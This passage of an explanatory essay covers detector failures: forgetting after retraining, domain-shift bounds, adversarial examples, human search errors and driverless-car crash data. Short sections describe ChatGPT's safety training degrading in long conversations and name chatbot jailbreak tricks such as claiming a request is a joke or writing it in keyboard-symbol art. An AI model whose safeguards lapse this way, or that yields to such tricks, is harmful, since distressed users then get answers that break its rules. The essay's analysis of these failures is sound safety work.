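Companies train chatbots to refuse certain harmful requests and to respond carefully to people in distress. Researchers have found that further training can weaken the refusals even when the new data is harmless. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes the adaptation of a large public language model, lists compromised safety, weaker reasoning and weaker general abilities as possible effects of forgetting. The cause may be the same as in the email filter, since ordinary questions and helpful answers include no requests that the chatbot should refuse. The developers of Jupiter-N added some of the original model's training data, and new examples generated by that model, to their training mix. This replay should protect refusals only if the replayed examples include some.

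Safeguards can also fail within a single conversation. OpenAI stated in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might respond properly when someone first mentions being in danger, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

OpenAI's explanation was that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. This differs from forgetting caused by retraining, because a chatbot's weights normally stay the same during a conversation. The input changes, since the model processes the earlier messages along with each new one. Long conversations may be rare in safety training, or the accumulated messages may outweigh what the model learned there, but OpenAI did not say which. Starting a new conversation removes those messages, whereas a refusal lost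 in retraining is missing from the first message onward for every user of that version.

OpenAI also said that the separate detectors it uses to block some content sometimes underestimated how serious the content was, so it was adjusting their thresholds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company later reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. The test conversations were chosen to be challenging, so this result does not show how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to help the model recognise danger that emerges gradually.

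### Testing a new version on old cases

To catch negative flips before a release, developers can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of labelled cases and examine every case that only the old version got right. They should count misses separately from false alarms. For a chatbot whose answers vary between runs, they also need to run the old version twice, because some cases will flip even without an update.

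The set needs many real cases. Suppose the new version misses 1% of the targets that the old one caught. A test with 100 such targets has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of revealing no misses. With 500, the chance is below 1%. As Yu and colleagues advise, a company whose detector relies on another company's language model has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the detector's instructions stay the same.

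A fixed test set can reveal only losses in the situations it covers. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted the intentions of other road users, and a test set without stopped school buses could not have shown how that change affected the cars' behaviour around them. Short test prompts can reveal that a model has stopped refusing a request after retraining, but they can't reveal a refusal that fails only after a hundred messages. To find that failure, testers have to place the same request at different points in conversations of different lengths.

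Old cases are also a poor test of whether a system can detect new kinds of fraud or malware, and concept drift can make their labels outdated, so that a correct alarm from the new version counts as a false one. Developers who add recent cases to the test set still need to keep the old ones, especially rare emergencies that may not have occurred since the last release. If they repeatedly adjust a new version until it passes the same cases, the test gradually becomes part of the training, and passing it is weaker evidence of how the version will perform on other cases.

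## What theory says about unavoidable misses

To draw conclusions about untested cases from a detector's test results, researchers have to assume something about how the tested and untested cases resemble each other. Under such assumptions, they can sometimes prove that errors will stay below a certain level, or that no detector can avoid them. Most of these proofs establish something narrower than the claim that detectors must fail, though people occasionally cite them as evidence for it.

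### How far errors can rise in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a detector can do when it moves from one setting to another. Their example is a spam filter trained on the mail of current users that must then sort the mail of a new one. Training picks the filter's rule, its fixed way of turning an email into an answer, from some class of rules, such as all weighted sums. For every rule in the class,

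error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + difference between the inputs + λ

- The error in the old setting is what an ordinary test measures.
- The difference between the inputs depends on how often rules disagree. For any two rules in the class, compare how often they give different answers on old mail and on new mail. The term is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules.
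- λ (lambda) is the error of the best single rule for both settings. Each rule has one error rate on old mail and one on new mail, and λ is the lowest sum of the two that any rule in the class achieves.

The proof compares the filter with the best single rule, called the joint rule. If the filter is wrong about a new email, either the joint rule is wrong too or the two disagree, so the filter's error rate on new mail is at most the joint rule's error rate there plus the rate at which they disagree. Their disagreement rate on new mail exceeds their rate on old mail by at most the second term. Whenever they disagree on old mail, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these bounds gives the formula. For example, if the filter errs on 3% of old mail, the inputs differ by 8 points and λ is 4 points, the filter errs on at most 15%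 of new mail.

Developers can estimate the difference between the inputs without labels by training a second classifier to tell old emails from new ones. The more accurately it does this, the more the inputs differ. But the estimate needs an allowance for sampling error, and this allowance grows with the complexity of the rules. For weighted sums of 999 inputs, with a million emails from each setting, the allowance in the published formula is about 68 percentage points. Large neural networks would need far more data, so the formula is more useful for understanding why detectors fail in new places than for predicting their error rates.

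An operator can't measure λ from unlabelled data alone, however much there is. Suppose that the mail looks the same in both settings, so the difference between the inputs is zero, and that 10% of it is about a parcel awaiting collection. In the old setting couriers send the parcel emails, and in the new one thieves do. A fixed rule gives the same email the same answer everywhere, so it is wrong about each parcel email in one setting or the other, and λ is at least 10 points. A filter that erred on 2% of old mail, and never on parcel emails, now errs on 12%. Without labels, the operator can't tell that anything has changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually takes at least some labelled data from the new setting.

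Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in practice, because people mostly agree on what spam is. That expectation also seems reasonable for detecting trucks in fog, since fog doesn't change what counts as a truck. It is less safe for sepsis, which hospitals and software makers have defined in different ways.

The formula gives an upper limit on error, so a large difference between the inputs does not prove that a detector will do worse. It also counts misses and false alarms together, so when real cases are rare, a detector can miss all of them and still stay within a very low limit.

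Only λ makes errors unavoidable. If λ is 10 points, every rule in the class errs on at least 5% of cases in at least one of the two settings. Developers can get around this by using a separate rule for each setting, or by adding an input that distinguishes couriers from thieves, such as the sender's address. A few labelled examples from the new setting also help. When Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether a text was positive or negative, they got the best results by giving the new examples extra weight while keeping the old ones.

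### Equal scores, different rules

The formula applies to whichever rule training produces, but an ordinary test may not determine which rule that is. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Suppose every fraudulent email in a collection contains both a link and a threat, and no legitimate email contains either. A filter that looks only for links and a filter that looks only for threats both get a perfect score on this collection. If a later fraudulent email contains a link but no threat, only the first filter will catch it.

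When training is underspecified, models from the same process can fail in different ways, depending on choices as arbitrary as the random numbers that set their initial weights. The X-ray model that learned to recognise hospitals is a different case, because its shortcut improved the test score. Any well-trained model would probably have learned that shortcut and failed in the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and trained 15 versions of the network, using five sets of initial weights for each of three variants of one component. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

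Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Hospitals measure it every morning for most patients, but also at other times for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test is a clue to what the staff already suspect. The researchers then moved every entry in the test records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart.

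Two of the versions differed only in their random numbers, yet the changes affected one version's risk estimates far more than the other's. Many estimates rose above or fell below the alarm threshold, mostly for different patients or at different times in the two versions. Some of these crossings would delay a warning or cause a miss. A hospital would have had no reason, based on ordinary test scores, to prefer either version.

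The random numbers do not explain everything. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. The copies differed much more on the pixelated photographs, but all lost roughly 56 points, so most of the loss in accuracy had a common cause. The experiment probably understates the effect of arbitrary choices somewhat, because developers make many others that the researchers kept fixed.

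Even when a problem is underspecified, developers may be able to find a better rule without losing accuracy. A version of the kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. But it is hard to know which cue to remove or test. In these experiments, a model's result on one special test was often a poor predictor of its result on another. The results also apply only to the particular trained model, so a developer who retrains a detector has to repeat the tests even if the data and design stay the same.

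### One reliable cue and many weak ones

The more accurate rule is sometimes the more fragile one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which this can be proved. Half the cases are real and half are harmless. One cue, which is either +1 or −1, points to the right answer 95% of the time. There are also many weak cues, say 10,000. Each averages 0.03 for real cases and −0.03 for harmless ones but varies by about 1 from case to case, so a single weak cue is nearly useless. But the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.01 and is on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. A developer who wants the highest accuracy will therefore rely on the weak cues.

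Now an attacker may change every cue by up to 0.06. This is too little to reverse the reliable cue. But it is enough to give the weak cues of a real case exactly the pattern of a harmless case, and vice versa, in the same way that tiny changes to many pixels add up. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for any detector,

accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × δ

where p is how often the reliable cue is right and δ is the detector's error rate without an attack. With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A detector with 99% ordinary accuracy has an error rate of 0.01, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

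A count of 10,000 ordinary cases shows why. The reliable cue is wrong in 500 of them, and in those the weak cues contradict it. A detector with 99% accuracy makes only 100 errors, so it must follow the weak cues in at least 400 of these 500 conflicts, or 80%. The attack turns the other 9,500 cases into conflicts that look the same, but in these the reliable cue is right. The detector can't tell the two kinds of conflict apart, so it again follows the weak cues at least 80% of the time and gets at most 1,900 of the 9,500 right. In the remaining 500 cases, the attack makes all the cues point to the wrong answer. The detector could get some of those right only by contradicting all its cues, which would reduce its accuracy on ordinary cases by far more than it raised its accuracy under attack.

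At 96% ordinary accuracy the limit rises to 76%, and a detector that uses only the reliable cue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. The limit is also less severe if the attacker only hides real cases, as a malware author would. The detector could then make all 100 of its ordinary errors false alarms, by flagging 100 of the 250 harmless cases in which the reliable cue wrongly indicates a real one. It would catch as many as 38% of the disguised real cases but, as with a lower threshold, it would raise more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

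More training data would not help in this problem, because no rule can be both very accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues designed it that way, so the proof alone does not show that real detectors face the same choice. But they found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network with ordinary training classified 92.2% of the photographs correctly, but none after an attack. Training on adversarial images raised its accuracy under attack to 41.9% but lowered its ordinary accuracy to 79.6%.

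### Whether real data force the choice

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the training methods cause this loss. They measured the distance between pictures of different categories as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures from different categories were 0.21 apart on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. In all four collections they examined, the smallest distance between categories was at least three times the size of the attack, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy pictures.

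If two categories of pictures are at least 2r apart, changing a picture by less than r leaves it closer to its own category than to the other. A rule that chooses the nearest category is then right on every picture, attacked or not. The problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such gap, because its cues overlap between real and harmless cases.

The proof shows that a good rule exists, but developers may not be able to find it, because the rule requires knowing every picture that could belong to each category and a training set contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues' best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 52.3%. The model that achieved it was 84.7% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 93.8% for a model trained in the ordinary way. They also warn that tidy research datasets may give a false sense of security. Photographs of cats and trucks are easy to separate,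 but a patient in the first hours of sepsis may have the same vital signs as one with a minor infection.

Another proposal is to use only cues that cause the target, since these should stay predictive when conditions change. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that this would resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness. But the proposal is hard to apply to many detectors because they rely on effects of the target. For example, a fever results from an infection, and a suspicious function call results from what a malware author wanted to do.

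Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence that many weak, easily disturbed cues are real patterns that people don't use, rather than accidents of the training data. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and picked another category at random, such as cat. They altered the photograph very slightly until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". After doing this to a whole collection, they trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, because the dogs were still plainly dogs, yet the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The visible content of the training pictures was essentially unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and these must contain patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

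On this view, a network that relies on such patterns is doing what its developers trained it to do, which was to use anything that predicts the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns too if they could perceive them. Whether a detector should use them probably depends on who can change them. A faint pattern in an X-ray may be a good sign of disease, but a similar one in a program file is a poor sign of malware if the malware's author can erase it without losing anything.

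Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial input works this way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced their main result but also made adversarial images that exploit blind spots of a single network. These images did not fool copies trained from different initial weights. Small random changes, such as cropping or slight rotation, restored the right answer in about 86% of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. Combining several separately trained networks might therefore protect a detector from the blind spots of any one network, but not from an attack on weak cues that all the networks have learned.

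### Why no program detects every virus

Fred Cohen's result about computer viruses is older than any of these and does not depend on statistics. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, counts a program as a virus if it can infect others, which means changing them so that they carry a copy of it, possibly in altered form. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, which examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker can then write a program that works as follows:

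1. It runs the detector on its own code.
2. If the answer is "virus", it does nothing.
3. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects another program.

If the detector answers "virus", the program never infects anything, and the answer is a false alarm. If it answers "not a virus", the program spreads, and the answer is a miss. Either answer is wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist. A detector that runs forever without answering also fails, because it was supposed to answer every time. The argument applies to machine learning detectors as well as hand-written ones, since both are programs and an attacker's program could run either.

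The proof shows that no detector can both catch every virus and clear every harmless program. A detector can still catch every virus by flagging everything. A company can get closer to a useful version of this by allowing only approved software to run, though this also blocks many harmless programs. The proof does not imply that errors are common, since a detector could be wrong about a few contrived programs and right about all the software that people actually use.

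Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch a large number of viruses. One of his example viruses marks infected files with the first line "1234567", so a detector can recognise it by looking for that line. The virus writer can respond by changing the line to "123456", and the detector's makers can then add the new line to their search. Cohen expected each side to keep adapting to the other. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly concludes that engineers should redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

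Cohen's proof does not carry over to most other detectors, because it needs a target that can run the detector and then change what it is in response to the answer. A patient's record can't do that. A student may well get an essay past a detector of machine-written text by rewording it until it passes, but the detector's answer does not change whether a machine wrote the essay, so the proof does not show that every such detector must fail.

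### Unavoidable errors and avoidable misses

In theory, a detector cannot avoid errors when the same input can come from a real case or a harmless one. Its operator can only choose between more misses and more false alarms. The same is true of a fixed rule when an input that is harmless in one place or year is a sign of fraud in another. Both limits depend on the information the detector receives. For example, a new blood test might distinguish two patients whose records now look identical, and the sender's address might distinguish a courier's email from a thief's.

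Many documented misses had causes other than these limits. By design, Uber's software discarded positions that its sensors had already recorded. Models of intensive care patients failed to react to very slow breathing partly because their training data contained too few examples of it. Malware detectors fall behind partly because human analysts can label only a small fraction of new programs, and hiring more analysts costs money. At Antioch High School, the cause may have been where the cameras stood or which of them ran the software.

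## Human and machine errors on the same material

People also miss things that are plainly visible. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are abnormal growths. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. Failing to notice something visible but unexpected while paying attention to something else is called inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and others like it.

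Later studies found the same effect. In an online survey, 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees answered questions about five patients. The last patient's chest X-ray had a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart, and only 34 respondents reported it. Another team used a realistic, medically important finding instead. They asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in chest scans, and 33 failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan.

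Hults and colleagues doubt that all such misses are inattentional blindness, because radiologists know they should report other abnormalities and may be half looking for them. Whatever the cause, the task radiologists are given clearly affects what they miss. In one study, radiologists routinely reading brain scans from 60 patients missed lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in 55 or 56 of the 60.

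Experience helps in some settings. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can make people more likely to miss something unexpected.

The assigned task limits what a detector finds even more than it limits what a radiologist finds. Software that scores only lung nodules can't report a breast mass of any size.

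### Why people miss rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. In a later experiment with guns and knives in luggage, the miss rate rose from about 20% when half the bags held a weapon to about 40% when 2% did, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

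Some of these volunteers may have answered "nothing there" too quickly, out of habit. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people caught many such mistakes if they could correct their last answer. Such hasty answers seem less likely from specialists who write a report on each patient. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, all six found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least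 one of them.

The two readings also differed because the six radiologists knew that the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so motivation probably does not explain the extra misses.

The effect is similar to raising a detector's threshold. False alarms fell from 27% in the experiment to 20% in the clinic, though the difference could be due to chance. Earlier laboratory work by other researchers found that rarity did not change radiologists' AUROC. This suggests they distinguish cancers from harmless tissue just as well when cancers are rare, but need stronger signs before they report one. A machine's threshold stays the same until someone changes it, so rarity alone does not make it miss a larger share of cases.

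People also miss a particular kind of target more often when it is especially rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of rounds of a phone game in which players screen luggage. Thirty of the 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* finds that people miss even serious road hazards more often when they are rare.

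Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that have failed, such as making people wait before they answer or showing them which parts of a picture they haven't looked at yet. Their own remedy was to mix in extra targets. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays containing a T and told the students afterwards where it had been, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with hardly any more false alarms. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. But the extra targets in the study helped only with real targets that looked much like them. Similarly, training KataGo on one kind of ring left it vulnerable to others.

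Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, a machine should help people in long searches for rare targets, because it does not have such lapses. How much it helps depends on whether it catches the targets that people miss.

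### Measuring whether two observers make the same errors

Researchers express error consistency as a number called kappa. Two observers agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If they are usually right, they will agree on most cases even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracies alone:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

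Suppose each observer is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of cases, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They disagree on the other 9%, and because they are equally accurate, each errs alone on 4.5%. Each errs on 10% in total, so both err on 5.5%. Kappa is 0 when their errors overlap no more than chance would produce and 1 when they err on exactly the same cases.

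In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used this measure to compare people with image classifiers. Both sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Each picture in one set of 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these pictures, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07, barely above chance, between a person and the network ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network whose design imitates the brain's visual system.

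The table shows what these values would mean for two observers who are each right 90% of the time.

| Pair with this kappa | Kappa | Cases both get wrong | Share of one observer's errors that the other gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Person and network | 0.07 | 1.6% | 84% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 4.0% | 60% |
| Two networks | 0.71 | 7.4% | 26% |

On these figures, a person would be a much better check on a network than a second network would. That assumes the person judges each case independently, which is less likely if they have already seen the machine's answer.

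A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin has no natural right answer. The researchers count the shape as correct, so a network that goes by texture gets many of these pictures wrong for the same reason. But the networks' errors were not much like people's on ordinary photographs either. People and networks were both right about 96% of the time on these photographs, and the more accurate networks tended to make errors less like people's. This evidence is weaker because only two people took that part of the test.

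### Better networks on distorted pictures

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise, low contrast or false colours. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. Training set size mattered most. Standard networks trained on between 14 million and 940 million pictures did much better than those trained on the usual million or so.

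More accurate models made errors more like people's on only five of the 17 sets of pictures: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and those with conflicting shape and texture. People were still more accurate than the models on these five. On sketches, a few models' errors were more like people's than like other models'. Models were more accurate than people on the other 12 sets, and the more robust models' errors were no more like people's than those of the less robust models. One model, Noisy Student, was considerably more accurate than people overall, but its errors had little in common with theirs.

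Most models made very similar errors to one another, even when their designs and training methods differed. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the models learned the same shortcuts from the same data. As evidence, they found that two copies of one design trained on different pictures shared fewer errors than two different designs trained on the same pictures. A hospital or airport that buys a second detector as a safeguard should ask what data its developers used, because a detector trained on the same public collection as the first may miss many of the same cases.

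These models are more than five years old. Newer ones handle common kinds of image damage far better, but in tests from 2026 some still did poorly on rotated characters and new viewpoints. Those tests measured accuracy rather than kappa, so they do not show how much the models' remaining errors overlap with people's.

### Whether adversarial images fool people

Adversarial images that also fooled people would suggest that people and networks share some weaknesses. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people altered photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each. In one session, participants pressed one button for a cat and another for a dog. The researchers had altered each photograph so that ten networks would choose the wrong animal. No pixel changed by more than 32 levels on the usual scale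 of 255, a change that is visible but too small to mislead someone with time to look.

An alteration might cause mistakes just by making the picture less clear. To check for this, the researchers also added the pattern of changes to the photograph upside down, which altered it by the same amount but hardly affected the networks. The table shows how many people did worse with the adversarial version than with each of the other versions. Some people took part in more than one session.

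| Photographs | People tested | Worse than on unaltered photographs | Worse than with the upside-down pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the adversarial pattern had no special effect on people, about half of them would do worse with it by chance, so 22 of 35 is a modest result. Averaged over all answers, the difference from the upside-down pattern was statistically significant for pets and vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes. The researchers also tested the same images on two networks they had not used to design them, and the images fooled these networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

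In another part of the experiment, people had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane, altered so that networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the networks' answer more often than chance would predict, but the effect was significant only when they answered quickly. Blurring or noise alone would not push them toward one particular wrong answer.

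Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that much fainter alterations can also influence people. When people have to choose between categories, the alterations make them slightly more likely to favour the one the attacker intended, though this does not mean that they mistake an elephant for a clock, as a network might.

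In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people adversarial images from five collections, including patterns that look like nonsense, and asked them to guess what label a machine had given each one. In eight experiments, people chose the machine's label over the alternatives more often than chance. This shows that people can make some sense of the machine's errors, but not that the images would fool them.

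*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even the weaker conclusion. It found that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied widely from image to image, and depended on which labels people could choose from. If people had to label a pattern of yellow and black stripes as either a school bus or a penguin, most would choose the bus because of the colour, without seeing a bus. When the researchers controlled for such details, agreement dropped to near chance.

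The results are compatible if people pick up some of the cues that networks use but give them little weight. For a detector's operator, it matters more that these images affect people much less than networks than whether people are completely immune. A person with a few seconds to look will recognise nearly all the images that fool a network, so human checking is valuable where attackers are likely.

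### Giving both sides the same limits

Chaz Firestone has also argued that many comparisons between people and machines are unfair. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises the argument as a distinction between performance, what a system does in a particular test, and competence, what it is capable of. A machine or a person may fail a test because of how the testers administered it. For example, a network that must choose from a fixed list of labels cannot answer that a picture looks like nonsense with some yellow in it. A person who can give that answer may seem wiser only because the test allowed it. Firestone proposes putting the same limits on both, as Zhou and Firestone did when they made people choose from the machine's labels.

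Elsayed and colleagues showed people each picture so briefly that the brain had little time to process it further, and blurred the outer parts of the networks' pictures to imitate the eye, which sees detail only near the centre of its gaze. In the tests on distorted pictures, people also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The finding that some networks are more accurate than people therefore applies to brief viewing, and Geirhos and colleagues expect that people would do better with more time.

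Humans and machines can't be tested on fully equal terms. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm trained to recognise pedestrians can run many trials without tiring, but has no knowledge of the street signs around them. A human driver can't set aside what they know about street signs. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, add that researchers tend to treat human perception as the reference point, which can lead them to misread what a machine is doing.

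Equal limits are right for finding out whether people and machines work in similar ways. Someone deciding which of them should watch for a danger needs a test in which each works under its real conditions. For a radiologist, these include as much time as the job allows and hundreds of healthy patients for every one with cancer. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test where half the patients had cancer, but 30% in the same practice's daily work. A machine that missed 20% would look worse than the radiologists in the test but better than the radiologists in their daily work.

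### Crash rates and kinds of crash

Waymo's driverless cars have lower published crash rates than human drivers. Waymo's safety researchers compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Per mile, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

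Both studies call for caution because Waymo employees took part in them and the human rate is an estimate. Many crashes never reach the police, so the researchers adjusted the human injury rate upward, and a smaller adjustment would reduce the cars' advantage. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver in a modern car would be a tougher comparison. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected that such mileages are too small to draw conclusions about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

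These objections are serious for deaths but seem too small to reverse the result for injuries. The cars have still failed in situations that most drivers would handle. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was facing backwards behind a tow truck. Minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. If one human driver had misjudged the pickup's movement, we would have had little reason to expect the next driver to do the same.

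A low overall rate can coexist with such failures because unusual situations make up only a small part of the total. Suppose drivers meet 10,000 familiar hazards and 100 strange ones:

| | Familiar hazards missed | Strange hazards missed | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 of 10,000 | 2 of 100 | 202 |
| Machine | 50 of 10,000 | 60 of 100 | 110 |

The machine misses about half as many hazards as people do, but 30 times as many of the strange ones. Replacing people with the machine would prevent 92 misses overall, but a few victims would be hurt in ways that no competent driver would have allowed. Whether that is acceptable is partly a moral question, but it also depends on whether the strange hazards stay rare. If an attacker can produce them at will, as happened with KataGo, or if the machine moves to a place where they are common, its lower overall miss rate no longer applies.

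People may handle the cases that a machine gets wrong less well than expected. In Austin, five human drivers also passed the school bus that a Waymo car passed. The car drove on only after a remote worker had wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

### How predictable machine mistakes are

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that machine errors differ from human errors in how strange they are, rather than in how frequent or severe. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, several times in a row, and when tired or distracted, and they often know when a question is beyond them. Large language models, according to the essay, make mistakes at "seemingly random times", on easy topics as well as hard ones, and with full confidence. Institutions have built their safeguards around human errors; for example,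 hospitals count surgical instruments before closing a wound, and casinos rotate their dealers. Schneier and Sanders conclude that machines will need new safeguards.

The most closely studied detectors make errors that follow patterns. Two networks with different designs share far more errors than two people do, which would be impossible if their errors were random. The errors also cluster, often around features that a person would not think of. Epic's newer sepsis model missed most cases among the youngest adults in one test, and old malware detectors miss malware that appeared after their training. Kellin Pelrine, who knew about a weakness in the Go program KataGo, could exploit it almost every time. Someone who has studied a detector can predict many of its misses, but a nurse or driver who relies on it usually can't.

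Human errors are also less orderly than the essay suggests. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched for Ts among Ls and saw every display twice, unchanged. When a display contained one clear T and one faint one, they missed a T both times in 17.8% of displays. When both Ts were clear, they did so in only 4.8%, about the rate expected if each miss were random. A fixed network normally gives the same score when it receives exactly the same picture twice, so in this narrow sense it is more predictable than a person. People also make mistakes that seem absurd afterwards. Hults and colleagues describe a patient who carried a 15-centimetre piece of catheter for 12 years, although doctors could have seen it on several X-rays and scans.

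A radiologist who is unsure can ask a colleague, but a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as one did when it misread adversarial digits. People can also be wrong without feeling unsure, since they have no reason to doubt themselves about something they failed to notice.

Schneier and Sanders concede that some strange behaviour in language models has human parallels. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change the result of an opinion poll. Some tricks that get chatbots to break their rules also work on people, such as claiming that a request is a joke. Other tricks work only on chatbots, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard symbols.

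The essay is mainly about chatbots and dates from January 2025, so it may describe current models less well. It suggests asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a person would find tiresome. This should help with errors that depend on the wording, but it can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. The high error consistency between networks suggests that asking a second model may not help much either.

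## Trials of people working with detectors

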